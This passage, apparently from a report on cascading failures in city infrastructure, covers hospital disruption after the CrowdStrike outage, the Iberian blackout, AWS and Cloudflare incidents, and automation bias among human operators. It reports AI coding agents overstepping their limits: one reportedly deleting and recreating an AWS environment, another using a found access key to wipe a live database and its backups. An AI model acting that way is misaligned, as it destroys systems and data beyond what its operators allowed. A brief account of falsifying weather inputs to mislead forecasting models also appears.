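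The outage forced airlines to cancel thousands of flights and disrupted banks, factories and ports. It also affected emergency services in several countries and some of the largest medical laboratory companies in the United States. Hospitals lost access to records and cancelled operations.

Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, measured the effect on US hospitals with a system they already used to detect ransomware attacks, which regularly contacted hospitals' internet addresses and data links. On 19 July, 759 of the 2,232 hospitals they could observe, or 34 per cent, showed disruptions. The researchers then investigated 1,098 affected services. They classed 239 as directly relevant to patients, including record systems, medical images and fetal monitors, and 169 as supporting hospital operations, such as staff rotas.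 Most of the rest were irrelevant to care or impossible to identify.

Of the services whose recovery the researchers timed, about 58 per cent were back within six hours, but 8 per cent took more than two days.

The timing leaves little doubt that the update caused most of these outages. The researchers counted 128 data-link failures on 19 July, compared with an average of six a day over the previous two weeks. The total of 759 hospitals is less certain, because part of it depends on a statistical threshold that a few hospitals might cross on any day. A service that can't be reached from outside a hospital may also still work on the wards. The study did not measure delayed treatment or deaths, so it cannot show how many patients were harmed.

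This was a common-cause failure, so an ambulance crew turned away from one hospital could well have found the same problem at the next. That makes diversion less useful than in a ransomware attack on one hospital. Hospitals often share systems, and the 299 whose data links failed belonged to 52 organisations, an average of nearly six hospitals each. If each hospital instead had an independent 34 per cent chance of disruption, all three in a small city would be hit only about 4 per cent of the time.

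### When an AI tool stops, and when it is quietly wrong

Hospitals can use AI, normally in an advisory role, to rank patients by urgency, move suspicious scans up a radiologist's list and forecast free beds. An outage like CrowdStrike's can disable these tools along with other hospital systems. Tully and colleagues include patient-flow systems among their examples and note that hospitals probably lost automated decision support, but they did not record how many of these systems used AI. The mortality studies also don't separate AI from other software, so they can't show the effect of losing AI alone.

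Losing a single advisory tool should usually do much less harm than losing the records. Staff notice when software stops sorting their scans by urgency, and they can go back to reading them in order of arrival while doctors telephone about urgent ones. In Copenhagen, alerts from cardiac arrest software added little to what trained dispatchers already recognised, so losing them would probably do little harm.

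A tool can also keep running but rank patients wrongly, for instance after a new scanner produces images that look different from those the tool was trained on. This would be a case of "AI as origin". Nobody switches to a fallback because nothing has visibly failed.

Suppose ten scans a week at one hospital show something urgent, and the tool normally moves nine of them to the top of the list. After the new scanner arrives, the tool moves only seven. Radiologists still read every scan eventually, so the hospital can count the misses, but a count this small also varies by chance. If the hospital investigates whenever it counts four or more misses in a week, it will have a false alarm about once every 18 months and will take about three weeks on average to notice the real fault.

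| What happens | When staff know | Urgent scans that lose their priority |
|---|---|---|
| The tool stops for six hours | Almost at once | Fewer than one |
| The tool stops for two days | Almost at once | Two or three |
| The tool misses three in ten, and staff count misses | After about three weeks | About six more than usual |
| The tool misses three in ten, and nobody counts | Perhaps not for a year or more | About 104 a year more than usual |

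In this illustration, the silent error delays more patients than a two-day outage, even though the tool still finds most urgent scans. Each delay is longer when more scans are waiting. If radiologists read six scans an hour, a scan at the back of the queue waits one hour when six are waiting and four hours when 24 are. The error therefore does the most harm when the hospital is already crowded, for example with patients diverted from elsewhere.

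Pooling data would reveal the fault sooner. If five hospitals use the same tool and develop the same fault, their combined misses rise from about five a week to 15. An alarm set at 12 would have an 86 per cent chance of catching the fault in the first week, and would give a false alarm only about once in six years. Without pooling, a shared error is harder to recognise, because hospitals that compare themselves with their neighbours find nothing unusual.

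Staff discover errors in bed forecasts much faster, since they can count the beds the same evening, but these errors can spread more widely. Suppose the software predicts that 60 patients will go home and only 50 do. If the hospital has already promised those beds to people coming in for planned operations, ten emergency patients have no bed to move to, so they stay in the emergency department described earlier and take up ten of its 40 places. The department can now treat only 7.5 patients an hour, fewer than it could when working on paper, and may have to divert ambulances even though all the hospital's computers are running.

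Mistakes in ranking patients are probably the slowest to detect. A patient whom the software wrongly ranks as low-risk may get worse hours later, but some correctly ranked patients do too. Staff may not connect the patient's decline to the ranking unless somebody compares past rankings with what happened to the patients.

A partial outage can combine both problems. If the laboratory link fails and staff switch to paper results, software that estimates a patient's risk may keep using yesterday's blood tests. The risk score can then stay low even when the new results show that the patient is getting worse. Staff know that the link is down, but they may not realise that the score depends on it.

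## Electricity, cloud services and AI models that many services share

Services with no direct link can fail on the same day because they depend on the same supplier, as hospitals did after the CrowdStrike update. Electricity is the most important shared supply. Cities now also share cloud services, which rent out computing over the internet, and increasingly share AI models.

### What stops when the power fails

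At 12:32 on 28 April 2025, power stations in Spain began to disconnect from the grid. Within about 90 seconds, the cascade cut power to all of Spain and Portugal, where demand was 25,638 and 5,900 megawatts, according to Digital Substation. ENTSO-E (2025), the association of Europe's grid operators, calls it the most significant event on the continent's power system in over two decades.

The association's 49-member expert panel found no single cause. ENTSO-E (2026) lists power oscillations, poor voltage control and generators that disconnected or cut their output quickly. Generators disconnect automatically to prevent damage when the voltage gets too high. Some that disconnected had been holding the voltage down, so it rose further and reached other generators' limits. None of the listed causes involves AI, so the label is "no known AI role".

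Many small solar installations also disconnected, some while the voltage on the main transmission grid was still acceptable, according to World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout*. This has the features of a common-cause failure, because devices with similar protection settings respond to the same voltage in the same way.

Services then fail in an order that depends mainly on their backup power:

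| Time without mains power | What typically stops |
|---|---|
| None | Electric trains, lifts, home internet routers, traffic signals without batteries |
| Minutes to an hour | Office computers and small network cabinets |
| Several hours | Mobile phone masts, traffic signals with batteries |
| A day or more | Hospitals, dispatch centres, data centres and water pumps that run out of generator fuel |

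Internet traffic in Portugal followed roughly this pattern, falling by about half at once and to about 90 per cent below normal within five hours, according to measurements by the network company Cloudflare. Home routers losing power would explain much of the first drop, and phone masts running out of battery power would explain much of the second.

Portugal took 12 hours to restore electricity, and Spain took 16. In the last Spanish district to be reconnected, a phone mast with four hours of battery power would have been out of service for 12 hours, while a hospital with enough generator fuel for 24 hours would have had eight hours' worth left. In a longer blackout, the hospital would also need fuel deliveries, which depend on open roads and working telephones.

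The Texas blackout of February 2021, in which AI had no known role, lasted for days. Extreme cold froze power stations and gas wells, and grid operators cut off 20,000 megawatts of demand to prevent a total collapse. The US regulators FERC and NERC jointly reported that most of the gas facilities they surveyed had no protection from these deliberate cuts. Some gas facilities therefore lost power and could no longer supply the power stations. Frozen equipment did more to reduce gas production, but the power cuts made the shortage worse. News reports of cascades hardly ever describe this kind of two-way damage, in which the electricity and gas systems disrupt each other.

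### Forecasts and data centres

The best-established use of AI on the grid is forecasting demand, wind and sunshine. In Britain, the non-profit Open Climate Fix supplies the grid operator with solar forecasts from a machine-learning model that uses satellite images. AI also controls some batteries, but the protective equipment that disconnects lines and generators mostly follows fixed rules.

When many operators use the same forecasting model, its errors can cause shortages for all of them at once. For example, ten cities might each keep 50 megawatts in reserve and have forecast errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 megawatts. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out. The standard deviation of the combined error is then 95 megawatts, and the pooled reserve of 500 megawatts will almost never run short. If all ten cities use the same model and it makes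 the same error everywhere, the standard deviation is 300 megawatts, and the reserve is too small about 5 per cent of the time. No city would notice the difference from the accuracy of its own forecast, which is the same in both cases.

Attackers could also cause such errors. Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, falsified only the temperatures that a forecasting model received from an online weather service. This let them push the demand forecast up or down without knowing anything about the model or the grid. In simulation, the false forecasts raised costs and forced operators to cut off customers. On a real grid, operators might notice the odd forecast or call on reserves in time, but an attack on a weather service could mislead every operator that uses it.

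Data centres run most AI models, and they can disturb the grid by disconnecting together. On 10 July 2024, a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia developed a fault. Equipment repeatedly tried to reconnect the line, which caused six brief voltage dips in 82 seconds. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (2025) explains that some data centres' backup systems counted the dips and, after three within a minute, switched to their own power and stayed on it. About 60 data centres disconnected, removing 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid.

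The sudden loss of demand raised frequency and voltage, and operators had to bring the voltage back down. The grid stayed up, but rising voltage is what disconnected one generator after another in Spain. Each data centre protected its computers sensibly, much as each robotaxi in San Francisco stopped safely. The label is "no known AI role" because the decision followed fixed rules, though demand for AI is one reason such large loads are now close together.

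### Amazon's address book, October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) is the largest cloud company. Late on 19 October 2025, one of its databases, DynamoDB, became unreachable in northern Virginia. Computers find an online service by looking up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which returns a numerical address. DynamoDB's entry for northern Virginia had become blank.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the blank entry to two automated programs that interfered with each other. A planner regularly writes a new list of addresses, and three identical updaters, kept separate for resilience, copy the latest list into DNS.

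1. One updater checked that its list was newer than the one in use, but then ran into unusually long delays.
2. A second updater installed a much newer list and began deleting old ones.
3. The first updater, still relying on its earlier check, overwrote the newer list with its old one.
4. The second updater deleted that list because it was so old, which removed every address.
5. The deletion left the records in an inconsistent state that blocked all further automatic updates, so engineers had to repair them by hand.

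The updaters were there to back each other up, but the fault could not have occurred with only one. The programs followed ordinary rules and AWS mentions no AI, so the incident is labelled "no known AI role".

Most of the disruption came after the repair (all times are Pacific):

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 pm | DynamoDB's addresses disappear |
| 2:25 am | Engineers restore them, and the database recovers within 15 minutes |
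| 4:14 am | Engineers begin restarting the system that manages Amazon's physical servers, which has stalled under its backlog |
| 5:28 am | Customers can start some new virtual servers again, but a backlog of network settings builds up |
| 5:30 am | Equipment that shares traffic between servers begins to lose connections |
| 7:04 am | Amazon Connect, a service for call centres, starts failing for a second time |
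| 9:36 am | Engineers switch off an automatic safeguard that is removing healthy equipment |
| 1:20 pm | Amazon Connect recovers |
| 2:20 pm | The main disruption ends |

The original fault lasted less than three hours and the whole disruption about fourteen and a half.

The server manager stalled because its requests expired before it could complete them, and each one then went back into the queue. Suppose a manager can finish 100 requests a minute and each request expires after ten minutes. If 5,000 arrive at once, it finishes 1,000 before the other 4,000 expire. Those 4,000 rejoin the queue behind their own expired copies. Unless somebody clears the expired copies, the manager spends all its time on them and finishes nothing useful. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". Its engineers limited incoming work and restarted the machines, which emptied the queues.

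The safeguard regularly tests servers and stops sending traffic to any that don't respond. New servers started before their network settings had arrived, so they failed the test, later passed it, and then failed again. These repeated changes overloaded the testing system, and the safeguard then took working capacity out of service.

Virtual servers that were already running kept working, so many customers could carry on, but customers had trouble starting new ones. An organisation that adds servers only when demand rises would therefore have been worst off in an emergency. At call centres using Amazon Connect, callers heard busy tones, error messages or silence, and some staff could not sign in.

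### An oversized file at Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare passes traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. Part of the filter is a machine-learning model that scores every request by how likely it is to come from a bot. The model needs a file listing the features to examine, and Cloudflare sends a new version of this file to its whole network every few minutes to keep up with new bots.

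On 18 November 2025 at 11:05 UTC, Cloudflare engineers changed the permissions on a database, which caused a query that built the feature file to return duplicate entries (Cloudflare, 2025). The file normally had about 60 features, and the software had room for 200. Cloudflare says the file doubled, but it must have more than tripled to exceed the limit. When the file exceeded the limit, the newer version of Cloudflare's traffic software crashed and visitors saw error pages.

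The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, which marks the request as coming from a bot. Customers who used the scores to block bots therefore turned away real visitors, while those who didn't use them noticed nothing.

Engineers took a long time to find the cause because the network kept recovering. The change was reaching the database's machines gradually, and only the changed machines produced bad files, so the file sent out every five minutes could be good or bad. The pattern looked like an attack, and Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, happened to fail at the same time. Staff stopped sending out the file at 14:24, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30.

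"AI as carrier" is the best label for the Cloudflare failure. It began with a database permission, and the model made no mistake with the data it had. But the fault spread through the data supplied to the model, which Cloudflare sent across its network within minutes and with fewer checks than it applied to customers' files. A traffic or hospital AI that receives frequent automatic updates would have a similar weakness.

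The outage also made it harder for customers to work around the problem, because many could not log in to Cloudflare's control panel. The login page used another Cloudflare service that had failed.

### Larger outages in 2026

A larger outage at Microsoft on 12 November 2026 cut off 450 million users from their email for nearly a day, according to *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026). The cause was a defect in the gateway servers that connect users to Microsoft 365. The defect came from a change that Microsoft had begun installing in July and that had run worldwide for more than three months without trouble, according to *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (Spiker, 2026).

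Three ordinary conditions then coincided, according to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026). Maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams messaging service had moved to the same gateways, and North American demand was at its peak. Servers stopped responding, and the system automatically moved their traffic to others. At the worst point, more than 80 per cent of the servers in a key gateway were down. If the remaining servers had received all the usual traffic, each would have had more than five times its normal share.

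Recovery from the global Outlook outage was slow because waiting traffic overwhelmed servers as soon as they came back, according to ABC News' *Microsoft identifies issues leading to global Outlook outage* (2026). *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (Endicott, 2026) adds that a containment system failed. Microsoft's tests had missed the defect because its laboratories used different traffic and less powerful machines.

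The outage affected organisations with little in common except their email supplier. *Microsoft Outage hits global operations* (Bickerton, 2026) reports that a Colorado jail could not process online bond payments because it did not receive the notification emails, and that New Zealand paused all visa processing. New York City's emergency management department warned of delays in reaching city agencies. Britain's National Health Service reported disruption, while a Toronto hospital network said patient care was unaffected, according to ABC News' *Microsoft Outlook outage impacts governments, courts, hospitals and universities* (2026). Most people do not report emergencies by email, which probably limited the harm.

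Microsoft denies that AI caused the outage, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*, so the outage is labelled "no known AI role". AI may have contributed indirectly to the wider run of failures that month, which included a router fault at the Federal Aviation Administration that led to more than 12,000 flight cancellations. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said companies were fixing security flaws on a much larger scale than before. AI models have found thousands of these flaws, and hurried fixes can introduce faults. This explanation is plausible, but Microsoft has published nothing showing that its July change was a hurried fix for a flaw found by AI.

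A power failure at a data centre can disrupt hospitals that still have electricity if they rely on its cloud services. In October 2026, a fault in an underground cable cut the main supply to one of Google's London data centres. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that banks, courts and hospitals had problems and that some Google services were down for about six hours. Google partly blamed a misconfigured industrial controller in the power system, and AI had no known role.

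### Outages caused by AI agents

AI agents now change the computer systems that companies rely on, and some have caused outages. In December 2025, Amazon engineers used the company's coding agent, Kiro, to change an AWS system. The agent reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which led to a 13-hour outage (Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, citing the Financial Times).

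Amazon blames an engineer's misconfigured access controls and says any tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. The interruption affected only a service that shows customers their cloud costs, in one of 39 regions. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to live systems.

The two accounts are compatible, because excessive permissions explain why the agent could carry out the deletion but not why it chose to. If the Financial Times's sources are right, the incident should be labelled "AI as origin".

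A clearer case followed in April 2026 at PocketOS, a start-up. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) reports that a Cursor coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus found an access key during a routine task, used it to reach the company's live database, and deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) gives the same time. This is an example of "AI as origin", and it shows why backups need separate access, because the agent could delete both copies.

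Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells security software for AI. The count does not give a failure rate because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed safely. Neither the Kiro nor the PocketOS case involved a city service.

Such cases could become more serious if companies put agents in charge of repairs. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, discusses a proposal to have agents respond first to faults and call a person only when they get stuck. He compares this to automating a control system with an agent that is itself extremely complex software. An agent could have spotted AWS's blank address record faster than people did, which would have shortened the outage. But AWS had no established procedure for its stalled server manager, and an agent would have needed to move as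 carefully as the engineers did to avoid making things worse.

### One model with many users

Hospitals and dispatch centres in different cities can unknowingly depend on the same AI model because their software suppliers all use it. The model can then fail all of them by going offline, changing or making the same mistake everywhere.

Outages are common, though most are probably small. Outage Roundup (2026), a newsletter, counted 388 at Anthropic and 337 at OpenAI in the 12 months to February 2026, but only 23 for Microsoft 365. These totals include minor incidents and depend on how readily each company reports trouble, so they are a poor basis for comparing reliability.

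Losing an advisory model matters most when staff are already busy. If a transcription tool saves 10 per cent of the time each emergency call would otherwise take, losing it raises a call centre's utilisation from 0.75 to 0.83, which is manageable. A centre already at 0.95 rises to 1.06, which is more work than its staff can handle, so its queue starts to grow. It could normally send calls to a neighbouring centre, but if that centre uses the same model, it will have slowed down too.

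Buying from two AI companies may not help if both rely on the same infrastructure. The Microsoft outage disrupted some of Anthropic's Claude services, for example. CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2025* (2025) puts the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at nearly two-thirds of the cloud market. If the three had equal shares and five city services each chose a provider at random, in proportion to market share, the chance that at least two would choose the same one of the three would be about 77 per cent.

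An update can also make a shared model worse while it keeps running. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, excessively agreeable, and withdrew it within days. The company later acknowledged that its pre-release tests had looked good. Although this happened to a chatbot rather than a city system, a hospital whose supplier used such a model could find that software it tested last month now behaves differently. A resulting failure would be classed as "AI as origin" because it would begin with the model.

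### Backups that share a fault

A second system greatly reduces the risk of failure if the two fail independently. If each is down 1 per cent of the time, both are down together 0.01 per cent of the time (0.01 × 0.01), or about 53 minutes a year.

Now let a shared cause, such as a common cloud provider, disable both systems 0.5 per cent of the time. Each is still down 1 per cent of the time in total, so other causes account for the rest. If c is the probability of the shared cause and q the probability that other causes disable either system at a time when the shared cause is absent, the probability that both are down is

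c + (1 − c)q²

With c at 0.005 and q at about 0.005, this comes to 0.5025 per cent, about fifty times the figure for independent systems. Almost all of it comes from the shared cause.

| Arrangement | Everything down together | Time per year |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent systems, each down 1% of the time | 0.01% | 53 minutes |
| Two systems, each down 1% of the time, with a shared cause | 0.5% | 44 hours |
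| Three such systems with the same shared cause | 0.5% | 44 hours |
| A system down 1% of the time and an independent backup down 10% of the time | 0.1% | 9 hours |

A third system with the same weakness saves only about 13 minutes a year. An independent backup saves far more, even if it is much less reliable, which is a good argument for paper forms and fixed signal timings.

Cloud companies divide their data centres into partly independent regions, and each region into zones. Uptime Institute's *Cloud availability improved in 2025* (2026) points out that applications spread across several regions or zones can survive the loss of one. During the AWS failure, customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use those copies. But some customers elsewhere in the world could not log in to AWS's control panel, because part of the login system depended on the Virginia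 region.

AI models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time. More accurate models tended to have more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

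Shared mistakes weaken the common safeguard of having a second model check the first. If two models' wrong answers match 60 per cent of the time, a hospital that investigates only when the models disagree misses 60 of every 100 cases in which both are wrong, compared with 33 if their wrong answers were random. The second model still catches errors that only the first one makes. The study covers models that are now more than a year old and mostly used exam-style questions, so the figure could be quite different for current models sorting patients or emergency calls. A hospital can measure it by running both models on past cases and counting how often they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

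## When human operators have to take over

The independent backup for an automated system is often a person. An engineer can set signal timings by hand, a dispatcher can pick an ambulance from a map, and a police officer can direct traffic at a junction where the signals have failed. To take over successfully, people must notice the fault, understand the situation, have the authority and working tools to act, and remember how to do the job, and there must be enough of them to do it.

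If each of these five conditions held 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold at once only 59 per cent of the time. In a large failure, the conditions are not independent, because a blackout that stops an AI controller can also leave operators with disabled screens and far more to do.

### Why automation leaves people the hardest work

The classic account of this problem is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants. Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to operators. Operators mostly watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

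Monitoring an automated system does not keep operators' manual skills up. A practised operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting with few adjustments, while an unpractised one overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. After years of monitoring, even a former expert may be unpractised. Yet something has usually gone wrong by the time operators take over, so they need more skill than normal and fewer other tasks. Bainbridge also worried that early automated plants relied on people who had learned by running them manually, and that the next generation would never have that experience.

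Greater reliability makes this worse. If a controller fails twice a year and five teams share the shifts, each team handles a real failure once every 2.5 years on average. With a controller ten times as reliable, the average is once every 25 years, and many operators would retire without having handled one. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. Exercises can provide some practice, but she pointed out that no simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of.

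### Noticing the fault

People are poor at watching for rare events. According to research that Bainbridge cited, even a highly motivated person can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An automatic alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

A controller can hide a problem by compensating for it. Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks one lane near a junction. The controller gives that road more green time, so the queue hardly grows until there is no more to give. An operator who watches only the queue gets almost no warning.

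Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88 per cent of its alerts were false, according to Sánchez's review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026). Clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they could not easily tell how often the model was wrong.

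Even operators looking at the right screen may rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it, a tendency called automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found that the accuracy of people interpreting X-ray images rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. For students, the figures were 13.0 and 9.6. At those rates, the AI would improve students' average accuracy if it was right more than about 42 per cent of the time. An AI adviser that improves its users' accuracy on average can therefore still reduce it when a fault makes most of its advice wrong.

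Sánchez also reviews an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82 to 46 per cent. Sánchez cautions that the AI was simulated, that it erred far more often than real systems do, and that no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

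A missing warning can mislead people too. In a study of ten British breast-screening readers, the readers detected a median of 71 per cent of the cancers that the AI had missed when they worked alone, and 39 per cent when they had the AI's prompts. A dispatcher who expects software to flag every urgent call could similarly overlook one that it fails to flag.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four negative studies tested experts on tasks from their own field, while many of the positive ones used paid online workers with little reason to check the AI's answers. Experienced dispatchers should therefore be less prone to automation bias than most people in these experiments. But they would have to take over while calls are piling up, when they have little time to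 check anything.

Training may not be enough to prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI could consult a language model's advice on six cases. For half the physicians, the advice on three of the cases contained serious errors, and this group reasoned less accurately than the other. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced the effect.

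### Understanding the situation and being able to act

Operators also need time to work out what is happening. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants manually might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over suddenly has to act without that preparation.

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, tested how 204 students took over from automation in simulated air traffic control. One version of the software moved aircraft out of each other's way by itself, while the other only highlighted conflicts (aircraft that might come too close) and left the decision to the student. Both versions missed six of 30 conflicts, and students using the less automated version resolved the missed ones faster.

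In both groups, students caught fewer of the missed conflicts when they were busier than usual or tired. A control room therefore can't solve the problem simply by automating less, because that usually gives people more work. The evidence on trust is mixed. Students were more likely to catch a missed conflict when they trusted the automation more than they usually did, but in an earlier experiment by the same group, rising trust slowed students down.

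People can understand a problem and still be unable to fix it, as happened to the San Francisco dispatchers on hold with Waymo's hotline and the Cloudflare customers locked out of their control panel. Bainbridge saw a similar danger for operators who are used to computer displays and lose them in an emergency. She favoured other engineers' suggestion to wire the most important measurements directly to the control room. For a city, that could mean a few cameras at junctions near hospitals, with video that doesn't pass through the AI platform.

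### Whether skills fade

The best-known recent evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland before and after their clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, 28.4 per cent of the time before the introduction and 22.4 per cent after. Sánchez treats this drop as an early signal, because the study compared only the three months before with the three months after, and the patients may have differed.

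Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
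|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Less experienced doctors found growths more often after the AI was removed, but this rise disappeared when the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination. The three doctors who had found the fewest growths at the start did few examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average. The results for experienced doctors are statistically compatible with a fall of up to about five percentage points, so the two studies conflict less than they seem.

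The Polish study also measured how doctors worked without AI while they were still using it for other patients, whereas the Norwegian study measured doctors who had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. That would help hospitals more than city control rooms, where operators would have to take over during normal AI use, with no time to readjust. Operators may also lose more skill than the doctors, who kept doing examinations themselves even when AI was helping.

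### Four ways to divide the work

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, set out four modes of human oversight for AI in critical infrastructure:

| Mode | What people do | Where they would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | Nothing in routine operation, which stays within preset safety limits | Balancing electricity within milliseconds |
| Human supervising | Watch, and override if necessary | Steady operation, predicting maintenance |
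| Human approving | Agree to each high-impact action before it happens | Restoring a service |
| Human setting goals and limits | Decide priorities and when to escalate | Large failures and unexpected crises |

An AI is advisory if it needs approval for every action and an AI controller in the other modes. Sharma and Pursiainen expect one system to combine several modes or switch between them. They have not tested the scheme and don't discuss signal timing or ambulance assignment, but some arithmetic shows how it might apply.

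Human operators cannot approve every green light. If the controller makes a decision for each of 300 junctions every ten seconds, it makes 1,800 decisions a minute. At five seconds per approval, the city would need 150 people doing nothing else. People can approve a new timing plan before it goes live, as city engineers do with Google's Green Light, and can set limits such as the longest permitted red at a hospital exit. The controller then has to choose each green within those limits.

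Ambulances are assigned slowly enough for a dispatcher to approve each assignment, but only if the approvals are brief. At 20 seconds each, 30 assignments an hour take ten minutes to approve, and 40 per cent more calls would mean 42 assignments and 14 minutes. But 20 seconds is hardly long enough to check whether the software has overlooked a nearer ambulance. If a proper check takes two minutes, 42 assignments require 84 minutes of work every hour, so a dispatcher working alone would have to let calls wait or accept most recommendations unchecked. People could still set the policy, such as how many ambulances to hold in reserve.

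Having operators approve each step the AI proposes is best suited to restoring power. After the 2025 blackout, Portugal took 12 hours to reconnect everyone and Spain took 16, so a minute to approve each step would have added little delay, while a wrong step could have blacked out an area again. People also have to decide whether hospitals, water pumps or telephone exchanges get power first. Approval also works for planning. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI advisory tools in a grid control room. It offers operators several plans to prevent overloaded lines within the next 24 hours, and they decide what to do.

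To prevent a blackout, equipment that protects power lines has to act within a fraction of a second, before anyone could read a request for approval. The Spanish cascade lasted about 90 seconds, long enough for supervisors to see alarms but not to understand them. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the system.

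### Many alarms at once

Supervision can also fail in slower emergencies, because one fault may set off many alarms. Suppose three operators each need two minutes per alarm, so together they can handle 1.5 a minute. If 100 alarms arrive in ten minutes, 85 are still waiting at the end, and the last will wait nearly an hour. If only 12 of the 100 are critical and the software reliably puts those first, the operators can handle the critical ones almost as they arrive.

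*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of ranking and AI advice in a simulated chemical plant. The study analysed results from 87 people, mostly chemical engineering students, who handled three faults. In the two simpler cases, an AI adviser that explained the fault and the steps to fix it helped people react and recover faster. In the third, which brought a flood of alarms, the adviser did not significantly improve the outcome.

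Ranking the alarms by priority reduced errors during the flood, compared with a group that had no ranking. This result is tentative because the researchers made 31 comparisons between the two groups, and one or two would probably look significant by chance. The AI advice showed no clear benefit, though it might have in a larger study, since only 21 people received it. Still, the results are discouraging for anyone relying on an AI adviser to help overloaded operators.

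*Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) proposes that software should track its operators' workload and direct their attention to what matters most. That could help when some operators are overwhelmed and others have little to do, but it would help much less in a citywide failure, when all of them are busy.

A few operators can manage more junctions by setting goals for the controller than by supervising each junction themselves. With a single instruction to keep the roads to the main hospital moving, an operator can change the timings at 300 junctions. Supervising them individually would leave 12 seconds an hour for each. Setting goals works only if the instruction covers what matters and the controller and signals are running. If the signals go dark, someone has to direct traffic from the road.

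### When there are not enough people

If 300 junctions lose their signals and 60 police officers are free to cover one each, 240 junctions will have no one directing traffic. The real shortage would probably be worse, because no officer can direct traffic for a whole 12-hour blackout. If officers need as much time off as on, 60 of them can cover only 30 junctions at a time. Five hospitals with six important junctions each would need every officer on duty. Officers also have to reach their junctions through the traffic they are meant to clear, while emergency calls are rising.

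If a short power cut affected 60 junctions, the same 60 officers could cover them all. A city might therefore use its plan successfully many times without learning that it fails in a large blackout, much as Waymo's remote assistants had coped with smaller power cuts before December 2025.

People can take over almost any single junction, ambulance or hospital ward, but a claim that they can do so across a whole city means little unless it specifies how many sites they can staff, how soon and for how long. A fire chief can plan around a commitment such as "Within 45 minutes we can staff 30 junctions for 12 hours", which also makes clear that the city's other 270 junctions will have no officer. Bainbridge similarly concluded that when a failure in an industrial plant requires more actions than people can carry out in time, machines must do some of them automatically.

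## Engineering that keeps a failure local

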